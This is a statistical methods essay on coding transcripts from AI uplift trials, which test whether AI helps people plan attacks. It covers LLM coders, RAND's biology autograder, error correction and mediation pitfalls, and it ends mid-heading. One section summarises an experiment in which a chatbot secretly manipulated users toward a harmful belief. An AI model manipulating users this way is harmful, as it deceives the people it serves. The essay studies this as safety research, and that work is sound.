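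A language model's coding can depend heavily on context and human oversight. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o scored pupils' written evaluations of scientific evidence with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.75. Kappa fell to −0.05, no better than chance, when the researchers stripped the context from the prompts and removed human oversight. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

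Repeated runs test only whether the model's labels are stable, since a model that mistakes [OPTION B] for a workable idea may do so every time. Rewording the instructions is a harder test because it shows whether a label depends on an arbitrary choice of words.

The fifth step needs fresh segments for the same reason that a revised codebook does. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes revising a rubric for a bioinformatics course after comparing GPT-4o's marks with those of teaching assistants. It warns that too many rounds of revision would fit the prompt to that sample. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* reports agreement figures for prompts chosen using five test transcripts, so it calls the figures developmental rather than confirmatory.

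### Agreement with human coders

Models do better at applying an existing codebook than at inventing one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a study of medical education transcripts in which GPT-4o agreed with human coders 96 per cent of the time. The average kappa was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so some kappas were much lower. Across the literature, kappa for this kind of task ranges from 0.46 to 1.0. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, Hila and Hauser (2025) had ChatGPT classify US case summaries with an established codebook. Their best method, which broke the task into steps, reached 77.5 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.74.

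The closest match to an uplift transcript is a set of 2,560 messages that educators sent to an AI platform. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to these messages. Because a message could receive several codes, they measured agreement by dividing the number of codes both coders assigned by the number at least one assigned. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person.

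The models look much worse on those figures alone, but a later comparison was nearly even. An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 human–model pairs where the researcher had a clear preference, they chose the human codes 51.5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8 per cent of its comparisons with people, GPT-5.5 won 49.1 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37.3 per cent. The nearly even overall result therefore depends partly on which models were included. It also rests on one person's judgement, and the preferred codes aren't necessarily correct.

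The results for individual codes are less encouraging for anyone studying attack plans. Models did well on codes with obvious wording, such as grading, but poorly where the coder had to infer an unstated purpose. For one such code, about adapting support to pupils' levels, the judge endorsed 86 per cent of the disputed human labels and 27 per cent of the models'. Distinguishing someone checking the price of [OPTION A] from someone pursuing it in earnest also requires inferring purpose. The models received each message separately, which may explain some of the failures, and they might do better if given whole episodes.

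Liu and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. When Claude Opus 4.8 reported confidence of at least 0.9, people agreed with its label 83 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in its lowest confidence band. Below 0.9, Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was a poor guide to whether people would agree with its label, and GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9. A rule that sends uncertain segments to people could therefore work well for one model and fail for another.

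### RAND's automated grader

RAND has built an automated grader for a related task, marking answers about biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it to score 11 models on knowledge questions and on written protocols for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary checks suggested that the grader matched human experts when both used the same rubrics, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study before anyone drew firm conclusions.

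A follow-up the next year gives more detail. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used 48 questions, each with an answer written by a small model, Mistral-7B. Each question had its own list of between 1 and 22 marking criteria. Three biologists with doctorates had graded every answer, and the researchers treated the average of their grades as the truth. They then measured how far other graders were from that average, as a share of the marking scale:

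| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| Three nonexperts | 18.7% | not tested |

The nonexperts were research assistants with at most introductory college biology. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts than the nonexperts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost by RAND's rough estimate, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. A simple comparison gives a statistically significant difference of 5.3 percentage points. Dev and colleagues prefer a comparison that controls for each grader's identity, where the difference is 1.5 points and not significant. But every grader was either a person or a model, so controlling for identity also removes most of the difference they wanted to measure. The smaller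 figure probably compares GPT-4.1 with a single nonexpert. The table has no row for an individual expert, so it doesn't show how close a fourth biologist would have come.

Larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric in one prompt, and smaller ones did better with one criterion at a time, though most of these differences could be chance. More elaborate methods, such as automatically optimising the prompt, gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made the grading much worse. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a newer test of laboratory reasoning, nevertheless gives its grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, one criterion at a time. An uplift study can try both the whole-rubric and single-criterion formats on pilot transcripts.

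### Why a rubric makes the job easier

A good result on RAND's questions does not establish that a model can judge an attack strategy. Biologists supplied much of the expert judgment in advance by writing a rubric of what a good answer had to contain, and the grader looked for those items. No such rubric exists for an idea that a participant thinks of during a trial, so the coder has to know, or find out, whether the idea could work with the attacker's means.

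RAND's answers were also self-contained, whereas the evidence about an episode may be spread over fifty exchanges. The coder must notice when the division of labour in one exchange depends on a much earlier mistake, or when a confidently worded plan relies on something only the organisers would supply. All 48 answers came from one small model. Today's best models write differently, and their mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

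Language models may be able to cope with the length of transcripts. Dev and colleagues also graded 70 logs of AI agents attempting biology tasks on a computer. Such logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens, yet GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of only 3.8 per cent of the scale. However, the experts had scored how far each agent got with its task, which a log can show fairly directly, but a transcript does not record whether an untried plan would succeed.

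Average error can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. With optimised prompts, four of the five models had the same error on these logs, 18.8 per cent, and identical test statistics, so they probably gave every log the same score. If so, a grader that ignored the logs would have been wrong by less than a fifth of the scale on average. Researchers should always compare a model with a rule that gives every segment the most common code.

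A model is better suited to the generalist's part of the work. If the prompt includes the experts' judgement of each option, the model only has to identify the option, record what the participant was trying to do, and apply the codebook, which is much closer to marking with a rubric. Because the experts' judgements are sensitive, the model should run on computers the researchers control or under an equally strict arrangement with its provider.

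### Refusals, fluent prose and shared mistakes

Models may refuse to label hazardous text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the released models scored about zero on one set of biology questions because they always refused. Labelling text is a different task from answering questions, but a safeguard triggered by the subject could block both. The AI-coded novice study included an unexplained "LLM refusal" code, which may have recorded this problem.

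Missing labels would matter less if they were random. Suppose 40 of 100 segments are realistic planning, and the model refuses to label 20 segments, of which 16 are realistic planning. Of the 80 it labels, 24 are realistic planning, so the share falls from 40 to 30 per cent, and the study loses 16 of the segments most relevant to it. Researchers should record each refusal, send the segment to a vetted human coder, and report the number of refusals in each arm.

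Fluent writing could mislead a model as it misleads generalists. Dev and colleagues list known biases of AI graders, including a preference for longer answers and for the grader's own output. Researchers can test whether fluency affects the model's labels by writing each expert-confirmed dead end both as rough notes and as polished prose, then counting how often the label changes.

A model's preference for its own output is a particular concern when the coder resembles the model used in the trial. If the trial model wrongly told a participant that [OPTION B] would work, a coder from the same family may make the same error and label the work realistic planning, which would make the AI's worst advice the hardest to detect. Using another developer's model should help, but models from different companies also share tendencies. In the study by Liu and colleagues, agreement between pairs of models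 ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, while agreement between models and people averaged 0.30. A majority vote among models therefore cannot replace an expert, because even when all five models assigned a code, people had assigned it only 63 per cent of the time.

Using a language model also lets researchers get the result they want by choosing the model and prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where no real effect existed, some combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4 per cent of cases. Even when researchers act in good faith, errors are likely to be common, since the best models tested led to an incorrect conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold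 for significance, as the results of small uplift trials often are. Newer models may do better, but researchers should still register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

### What errors do to a total

Two figures describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no code. Sensitivity is the share of true shortcuts that the coder marks as shortcuts, and specificity is the share of other segments that the coder correctly leaves unmarked. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and 200 of 1,000 segments are shortcuts:

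| | Marked as a shortcut | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shortcuts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other segments | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The model reports 24 per cent instead of 20, and a third of the segments it marks are not shortcuts. Rearranging the same arithmetic recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

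Here this is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.14 / 0.70, which is 20 per cent.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates. If the human-coded sample contains 20 shortcuts and the model finds 16 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be between about 0.58 and 0.92, which puts the true rate between 17 and 29 per cent even if the specificity is exact. A small error in specificity matters too, because it applies to the many segments that aren't shortcuts. With an observed rate of 8 per cent, the formula gives a negative rate, which suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

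Error rates that differ between arms are a bigger problem because they can create a false effect. Suppose the true rate is 20 per cent in both arms, but the model's specificity is 0.80 in the treatment arm and 0.90 in the control arm because it mistakes thorough AI prose for writing to please the graders. The measured rates would be 32 per cent in the treatment arm and 24 per cent in the control arm, an 8-point effect that doesn't exist. Each arm needs to be corrected with its own error rates, because using the average specificity of 0.85 for both would give estimates of 26 and 14 per cent and increase the false effect to 12 points.

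### Correcting with a random expert sample

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show how much can go wrong without a correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90 per cent accurate, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 40 per cent of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, has experts label a random sample and uses the differences to correct every later estimate. Each segment receives a corrected label:

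corrected label = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the predicted label, *Y* is the expert's label, *R* is 1 if an expert coded the segment and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability that the segment entered the expert sample. In the simplest version, *g* is the model's own label, with 1 for a shortcut and 0 for anything else. If experts check one segment in ten and find that the model wrongly labeled one a shortcut, that segment's corrected label is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. This value is meaningless for a single segment, but the corrected labels have the right average because each error the experts find represents about ten like it.

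The same calculation removes the false effect in the previous example. For simplicity, the sample here reproduces the model's error rates exactly:

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked as shortcuts by the model | 240 | 320 |
| Segments checked by experts | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly marked, among those checked | 8 | 16 |
| Missed, among those checked | 4 | 4 |
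| Corrected count | 240 + 10 × (4 − 8) = 200 | 320 + 10 × (4 − 16) = 200 |

Researchers can then regress the corrected labels on the arm. In the full method, *g* comes from a statistical model that predicts the expert's label from the AI's label and other facts about the segment. Egami and colleagues fit this model on expert-coded segments from other parts of the data, so that it cannot have memorised the labels it predicts.

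The AI's labels need not be accurate, but every segment must have a known, nonzero chance of being sent to an expert. Researchers may sample one arm or one code more heavily if they use the right *π*. If experts see only the segments that the model marked as shortcuts, no formula can recover the ones it missed. The corrected labels are meant to be the outcome variable in a regression. Using them to explain participants' scores would add noise to the explanatory variable and tend to hide a real relationship, so that analysis needs a different form of the correction.

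Prediction-powered inference uses a similar idea. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes it as a general way to obtain valid p-values and confidence intervals from any model's predictions. For a simple rate, the estimate is the rate among the AI's labels minus the AI's average error in the expert sample. In the control arm, that is 24 per cent minus 4 percentage points, or 20 per cent.

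Neither method makes a poor coder informative. The next table gives approximate 95 per cent margins of error for one arm's shortcut rate, treating segments as independent:

| Labels used | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | ±7.8 points |
| 100 expert labels and 1,000 AI labels, 12% of them wrong | ±6.9 points |
| 100 expert labels and 1,000 AI labels, 2% of them wrong | ±3.6 points |
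| 1,000 expert labels | ±2.5 points |

The model in the worked example is wrong 12 per cent of the time, and its thousand labels barely improve on the experts' hundred. The real margins of error would be wider, since segments from one participant tend to resemble each other. Baumann and colleagues found the same limitation in practice, where corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

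Very small expert samples also make the intervals less reliable. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that design-based supervised learning with 25 expert labels produced intervals with more than 86 per cent coverage on every task. That is good for so few labels, but coverage could still be below the usual 95 per cent.

Both methods correct the AI's labels towards the experts', so they can't remove a mistake that the experts share. Liu and colleagues found several codes that trained people agreed on but applied too narrowly, at least in the view of the study's independent judge. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the human labels also contain errors. If two experts label the sample, researchers can run the correction once with each expert's labels.

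## How are coded strategies linked to outcome scores?

Coders label segments of a transcript while graders score whole plans, so researchers first turn each participant's labels into a number that can be compared with the score. They then decide how to interpret any link between the two. Participants who took a shortcut may have scored higher because the shortcut earned marks, because able people are better at finding shortcuts, or because access to AI led to both.

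### From segments to participants

Suppose participants P and Q each spend ten hours on ten episodes, and both take shortcuts:

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Any shortcut | Yes | Yes |
| Share of episodes that are shortcuts | 10% | 40% |
| Share of time spent on shortcuts | 2% | 30% |
| Order of events | One shortcut, straight after a dead end | Four shortcuts at the start, then realistic planning |
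| Final plan depends on a shortcut | Yes | No |

Q appears to rely more on shortcuts when measured by share of episodes or time, but it dropped all four shortcuts before finishing, so only P's score can include marks for a shortcut.

Recording only whether a code ever occurred treats P and Q alike. The study by Scale AI and SecureBio showed that it also favours long records. Using the code's share of all episodes allows for length, but that share depends on everything else the participant did. If AI helps someone get through 20 episodes instead of 10, and two are shortcuts either way, the share of shortcuts falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Researchers should therefore report the counts as well.

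The order of coded strategies can show what led to what. In *Taking a Closer Look*, Stadler, Fischer and Greiff (2019) used a script to reduce each pupil's work on a computer task to a string of S's and M's, where S was an experiment with a simulated system and M was a change to the pupil's diagram of how the system worked. They then counted short runs such as SSM, known as n-grams. An uplift study could use its main codes as the letters and count how often a shortcut directly follows a dead end. But five codes make 25 possible pairs and 125 possible triples, and most uplift trials have fewer than 125 participants.

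Graders mark only the final plan, so the best measure for explaining a score is usually whether that plan depends on the coded step. To judge this, the coder replaces the step with whatever the attacker would otherwise have and asks whether the rest of the plan would still work. This measure leaves out abandoned work, so a study of dead ends also needs a count or a share.

### Three questions about strategies and scores

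| Question | Comparison | Does randomisation protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI access change strategies? | The strategy measure in the treatment arm and in the control arm | Yes |
| Do strategies go with scores? | Scores of people who did and did not use a strategy, within each arm | No, because participants chose their own strategies |
| Do strategies explain the effect of access? | The part of the uplift that comes through the strategy, and the rest | Only partly, because researchers randomised access but not strategy |

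Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else that participants bring. If people with AI take more shortcuts, access to AI is the likely cause, provided the records and the coding are equally good in both arms.

Random assignment to arms does not make people who took a shortcut comparable to those who did not, because the two groups may differ in skill. Pooling the arms adds a second bias. If AI raises everyone's score by two points and also leads people to ask for more explanations, those who ask for explanations will score higher in the pooled data even if explanations are useless. Comparing people within each arm removes this second bias but not any differences in skill.

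Claims about why AI helps, such as Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that error correction explains the uplift, are harder still to support.

### A strategy in the PISA log files

The best-known example of linking a coded strategy to scores comes from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds*, studied the records of a 2012 task named Climate Control. Pupils used three sliders to find out which controlled temperature and which controlled humidity, then drew lines to show the connections. A good method is to move only one slider at a time. The public data for this task cover 30,224 pupils in 42 countries and economies, according to *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data*.

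Greiff and colleagues found that pupils who varied one thing at a time did much better on the task. *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data* reports that the strategy in their study also had a strong positive correlation with overall problem-solving performance, both among individuals and among countries.

The correlation with overall performance may not mean that the strategy itself raised scores, because moving the sliders one at a time in Climate Control can't earn marks on a different task. Pupils who did it probably understood something that also helped them on other tasks, or were more able or more motivated. Using the strategy is therefore partly a sign of a good problem-solver, and the correlation doesn't show how much a weak pupil would gain by adopting it.

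Stadler and colleagues give full counts for a similar task. They analysed records from 1,399 Finnish ninth-graders, who played a handball coach and had to work out how three kinds of training affected motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. Pupils received credit for the strategy if they varied each kind of training on its own at least once:

| | Solved the task | Did not solve it | Share who solved it |
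|---|---|---|---|
| Used the strategy | 523 | 143 | 79% |
| Did not use it | 21 | 712 | 3% |

(The paper gives a chi-square statistic of 401 for this table, but the counts produce about 840. The relationship is very strong with either figure.)

Few codes in an uplift study could predict scores this well, because an attack plan can succeed or fail for many reasons. The handball task has one correct answer and practically one way to find it.

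Even here, 143 pupils used the strategy and failed. They took about as much time and made about as many moves as the successful pupils. These 143 pupils ran four experiments in a row without changing the diagram 29 times, or about 0.20 times per pupil, compared with 42 times, or about 0.08 per pupil, among the 523 who succeeded. Perhaps pupils did better when they recorded each finding before going on to the next. But only 25 pupils produced any such sequence, so a few of them could account for the difference.

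A broad code can also combine good and bad versions of a strategy. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* divided the one-thing-at-a-time strategy into several types. Only isolated variation, which made up 45 per cent of the strategy's uses, reliably led to correct solutions whatever the pupil's age and the problem's complexity. In an uplift study, a single code for checking the AI's answers could hide similar differences.

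### Replies to a manipulative AI

A closer parallel to an uplift transcript comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. The 250 people in the control arm used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used an interface that began to point out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden aims after its third reply.

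Participants rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim in the control arm and 3.3 points in the arm with warnings. Because the researchers assigned the interface at random, this is good evidence that the warnings reduced the chatbot's influence, at least within one session.

The researchers then coded all 1,927 messages that people in the warned arm sent. They identified 16 strategies, such as asking for the other side of the argument, and grouped them into five categories. For each person, they calculated the share of messages in each category and correlated it with the change in belief:

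| Category | Share of messages | Correlation with movement towards the chatbot's aim | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on without resistance | 40.5% | +0.28 | below 0.001 |
| Showing emotion or disbelief | 7.0% | −0.22 | below 0.001 |
| Arguing with the content | 28.4% | −0.13 | 0.044 |
| Redirecting how the chatbot responds | 24.0% | −0.13 | 0.047 |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | −0.08 | 0.198 |

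Smith and colleagues treat these results as exploratory and do not claim that any strategy caused resistance. They point out that people who were harder to persuade may have pushed back more. Their caution is justified for two other reasons. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in belief change, and the correlation for redirecting the chatbot fell to −0.07 and was no longer significant when the researchers used ranks.

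The five correlations also depend on one another. Nearly 96 per cent of messages were assigned to only one category each, so participants with a larger share of messages without resistance had a smaller share left for the other categories. The correlation for confronting the chatbot's motives is based on few people. About 89 messages received that code, so even if each came from a different person, at least 149 of the 238 participants never did it.

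The researchers coded only the warned arm, so the codes can't show whether the warnings changed how people replied, or whether such a change explains the 12-point difference in belief. Coding the control conversations would answer the first question and help with the second. Both arms had the same experience until the chatbot's third reply, so the messages before that point show how readily each person pushed back before the treatment began, which researchers could safely adjust for.

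### Why controlling for shortcuts can mislead

An analyst who suspects that shortcuts inflated the uplift can get a false result by dropping everyone who took one or by controlling for shortcut use in a regression, even if the trial was perfectly randomised.

Suppose each arm has ten experienced and ten inexperienced participants. Experienced people score 7 and inexperienced people score 4. A shortcut adds one point, and the AI helps only by making the shortcut easier to find:

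| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, took the shortcut | 5 people scoring 8 | 10 people scoring 8 |
| Experienced, did not | 5 people scoring 7 | None |
| Inexperienced, took the shortcut | None | 5 people scoring 5 |
| Inexperienced, did not | 10 people scoring 4 | 5 people scoring 4 |
| Average of everyone | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Average of those who took the shortcut | 8.0 | 7.0 |
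| Average of those who did not | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The uplift is 0.5 points and comes entirely from the shortcut, so an analyst who drops the people who took it should find no difference between the arms. Instead, the treatment arm appears to be a full point worse. Comparing only the people who took the shortcut produces the same result, as does a regression that controls for it.

The remaining groups differ in experience. Without AI, half of the experienced people miss the shortcut and stay in the comparison. With AI, they all find it and drop out, leaving only inexperienced people in the treatment arm. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the bias in general. In a simplified form:

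apparent effect = true effect + *g* × (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

Here *g* is how much an unmeasured trait adds to the score, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the shares of people with that trait among those left in the treatment and control arms. In the example, experience adds three points. Among people who did not take the shortcut, none in the treatment arm and a third in the control arm are experienced. The apparent effect is therefore 0 + 3 × (0 − ⅓), or −1.

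Montgomery and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in an experiment of their own. They showed 1,234 people recruited online a short biography of a Colorado judge. For a random half or so, it added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. That sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. The researchers then deliberately analysed the data badly, using how far each person thought the judge's ideology was from their own:

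| Analysis | Apparent effect of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Everyone, no control | −0.214 |
| Controlling for ideological distance | −0.057 |
| Only people who felt close to the judge | +0.257 |
| Only people who felt far from her | −0.460 |

The sentence made the judge seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. People who felt close to her in the treatment arm were much more conservative than those who did in the control arm. The effect reversed direction among people who felt close to her.

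This mistake is common among trained researchers. Of 75 political science experiments published in three leading journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 controlled for something the treatment could have affected, or dropped participants because of it. Testing for balance is not an adequate defence, because equal numbers of people may take shortcuts in both arms while the kinds of people who take them differ.

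Some versions of the mistake are less obvious. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment that emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials replied to 64.8 per cent of the emails from Latino names and 70.5 per cent of those from white names. The original researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but this comparison included only officials who replied, and the sender's name had affected who replied. An uplift study would have the same problem if it compared how well each arm carried out [STEP] only among participants who attempted it. Dropping people who guessed the study's purpose is also risky, because access to the AI may have helped them guess.

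Researchers can avoid much of this by measuring experience, subject knowledge and skill with AI before assigning participants to arms, then using those measures as controls or to define subgroups. They should analyze everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including control participants who secretly used a chatbot. The result is the effect of being offered AI access, which may understate the effect of using it.

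### What mediation analysis has to assume

Causal mediation analysis tries to divide an effect into the part that comes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. In an uplift study, the mediator could be whether the participant took a shortcut. Let *M*(1) be the strategy a participant would use with AI and *M*(0) the strategy the same person would use without it. *Y*(*a*, *m*) is the score with access *a* and strategy *m*, where *a* is 1 for AI and 0 for the internet alone. The average uplift is then:

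uplift = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]

It has two parts:

through the strategy = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))]

not through the strategy = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]

Both parts contain *Y*(1, *M*(0)), the score someone would get with AI while using the strategy they would have chosen without it. No trial can observe this score directly, so researchers have to infer it.

They often use two regressions, where *A* is the assigned arm and the *e* terms are whatever the equations leave unexplained:

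*M* = *i*₁ + *aA* + *e*₁

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c*′*A* + *bM* + *e*₂

The estimated effect through the strategy is *a* × *b*, and the rest of the effect is *c*′. In the shortcut example, AI raised the share of people taking the shortcut from 25 to 75 per cent, so *a* is 0.5. Within each arm, people who took it scored three points more than those who did not, so *b* is 3. The estimated effect is therefore 1.5 points through the shortcut and −1 point otherwise. The true figures are 0.5 and zero. Because the two estimates add up to the correct uplift of 0.5, checking the total does not reveal the error.

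The regressions would have been right under an assumption that statisticians call sequential ignorability. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) writes its two main conditions roughly as follows, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and *X* is what researchers measured about each person beforehand:

{*Y*(*a*′, *m*), *M*(*a*)} ⊥ *A*, given *X*

*Y*(*a*′, *m*) ⊥ *M*(*a*), given *A* = *a* and *X*

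The upper line means that assignment to an arm is unrelated to how people would behave or score, and randomisation guarantees this. The lower line means that, among people in the same arm with the same measured traits, the choice of strategy is unrelated to how well they would score. Randomising access doesn't guarantee that. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* gives the example of a trial for job seekers in which the mediator was confidence in looking for work. Analysts had to assume that they had measured every common cause of confidence and the outcome, which they couldn't check.

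If the researchers in the shortcut example had recorded experience beforehand and added it to the second regression, they would have recovered the correct figures. But every experienced participant with AI took the shortcut, so the data would still include no scores for such people without it. The regression estimates those scores by assuming that the shortcut adds the same amount to everyone's score. Mediation analysis normally also requires some people of each kind to use each strategy in each arm.

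Measuring traits beforehand can't account for confounders that AI access itself creates. Suppose AI saves time, and participants use that time both to look for shortcuts and to write a better plan. The spare time then affects both the strategy and the score. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) lists other mediators of this kind among the typical reasons the assumption fails in randomised experiments. Such mediators are likely in an uplift study with several coded strategies, because realistic planning, dead ends and shortcuts all compete for the same hours.

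*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) points out that researchers can't test sequential ignorability directly, even in a randomised experiment, and treats sensitivity analysis as essential. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the conclusion. If a modest difference in participants' experience could account for the whole estimated effect through shortcuts, the study has little evidence for that effect. Errors in the coders' labels also distort the estimates of how much of the total effect runs through shortcuts and how much doesn't. In most small uplift trials, a mediation analysis is therefore best treated as a source of ideas for the next experiment.

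### Rescoring the plans

A simpler approach is to leave everyone in the study and take away the marks that shortcuts earned. Suppose each arm has 20 participants. The treatment arm averages 6.2 and the control arm 5.0. Eight participants with AI and two without it each earned three points from a shortcut:

| | Treatment arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original average | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
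| Points removed | 8 × 3 = 24 | 2 × 3 = 6 | |
| Reduction in the average | 24 / 20 = 1.2 | 6 / 20 = 0.3 | |
| Rescored average | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

If *k* is the number of points removed per shortcut, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of the treatment and control arms that lose points, then:

rescored uplift = original uplift − *k* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Subtracting 3 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.9, from the measured uplift of 1.2 leaves 0.3. Three-quarters of that uplift came from marks that depended on features of the exercise.

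Rescoring keeps the protection of randomisation because every participant still has a score and stays in their arm. The study then measures only the marks that don't depend on a shortcut, instead of all marks.

Researchers should report both the original uplift (1.2) and the rescored uplift (0.3), so that readers can see how much of the improvement came from shortcuts and how much the rescored figure depends on the coders' decisions. The original uplift measures how much AI improved performance on the task as graded, and readers can compare it with earlier trials that used the same rubric. The rescored uplift measures how much of that improvement remains without credit for the exercise's special features.

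The rule for removing points should be preregistered because the remaining uplift depends on it. Removing two points per shortcut would leave an uplift of 0.6, and removing four would leave none. One workable rule is to blank out the shortcut in each affected plan, along with any later step that can't work without it, and have graders who don't know the plan's study arm score it again. The rule should also cover cases where several steps depend on the same shortcut or a score would fall below the bottom of the scale.

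The rescored uplift doesn't estimate what would have happened without the shortcut, because the eight participants with AI who took it would have spent their time on something else, perhaps on an honest solution to the same step. The uplift would have been 0.9 (averages of 5.8 and 4.9) if all ten shortcut-takers had regained two of the three points they lost, 1.5 if only those with AI had regained all three, and zero if only the two in the control arm had regained all three. The coded transcripts aren't enough to determine which case is closest, although they may show whether someone had started on another solution before noticing the shortcut.

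To find out, researchers would have to run the exercise without the shortcut. They could randomly give half of each arm instructions that promise [RESOURCE] and the other half instructions that don't. They could then measure uplift directly among participants without the promise, with no deductions. This design needs more participants, because each comparison uses only half of them, and it works only for a shortcut the researchers already know about.

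### Teams, small samples and many tests

When a team writes one plan, the study has one score per team, however many people contributed. RAND's main comparison had twelve plans, not 36. Strategies spread within a team too, so three teammates provide less information than three strangers. A common approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The effective number of independent observations is *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *N* is the number of participants, *m* is the team size, and *r* is the correlation between teammates. For 60 people in teams of three, a strategy measure with a correlation of 0.5 gives about 30 independent observations. Teammates share one plan score, so its *r* is 1 and the effective number is 20. Coding hundreds of segments doesn't raise that number. The simplest solution is to combine each team's labels into one measure,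 counting a shared episode once, and compare teams.

With very few teams, a permutation test is easier to defend than formulas designed for large samples. The analyst lists every way the teams could have been divided between the arms and counts how many divisions produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Eight teams can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

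Trials with individual participants are often too small as well. In the rescoring example, shortcuts were four times as common with AI (eight people against two), but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6.5 per cent of the time. The uplift of 1.2 points is no more certain, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.5 if scores within each arm have a standard deviation of two points.

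Detecting correlations between strategies and scores takes even larger samples. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The strongest correlation in the manipulative-AI study was 0.28, and a study would need nearly 100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one of that size. Small trials that find a significant correlation will therefore tend to exaggerate it.

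Having many possible analyses makes false positives more likely. Three main codes, five ways of turning them into participant measures, and two versions of the score give 30 possible tests. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 79 per cent. The tests overlap, so the actual chance would be somewhat lower, but still far above 5 per cent.

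A Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. Smith and colleagues applied it to their ten main comparisons of how people judged the chatbot, and all ten remained significant. They reported that they did not correct the correlations for reply strategies. Correcting the five correlations with the direction of belief change would have lowered the threshold to 0.01, and only those for carrying on without resistance and for showing emotion or disbelief would have remained significant. An uplift study could likewise correct its preregistered main comparisons and label everything else exploratory.

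### When the same experts code and grade

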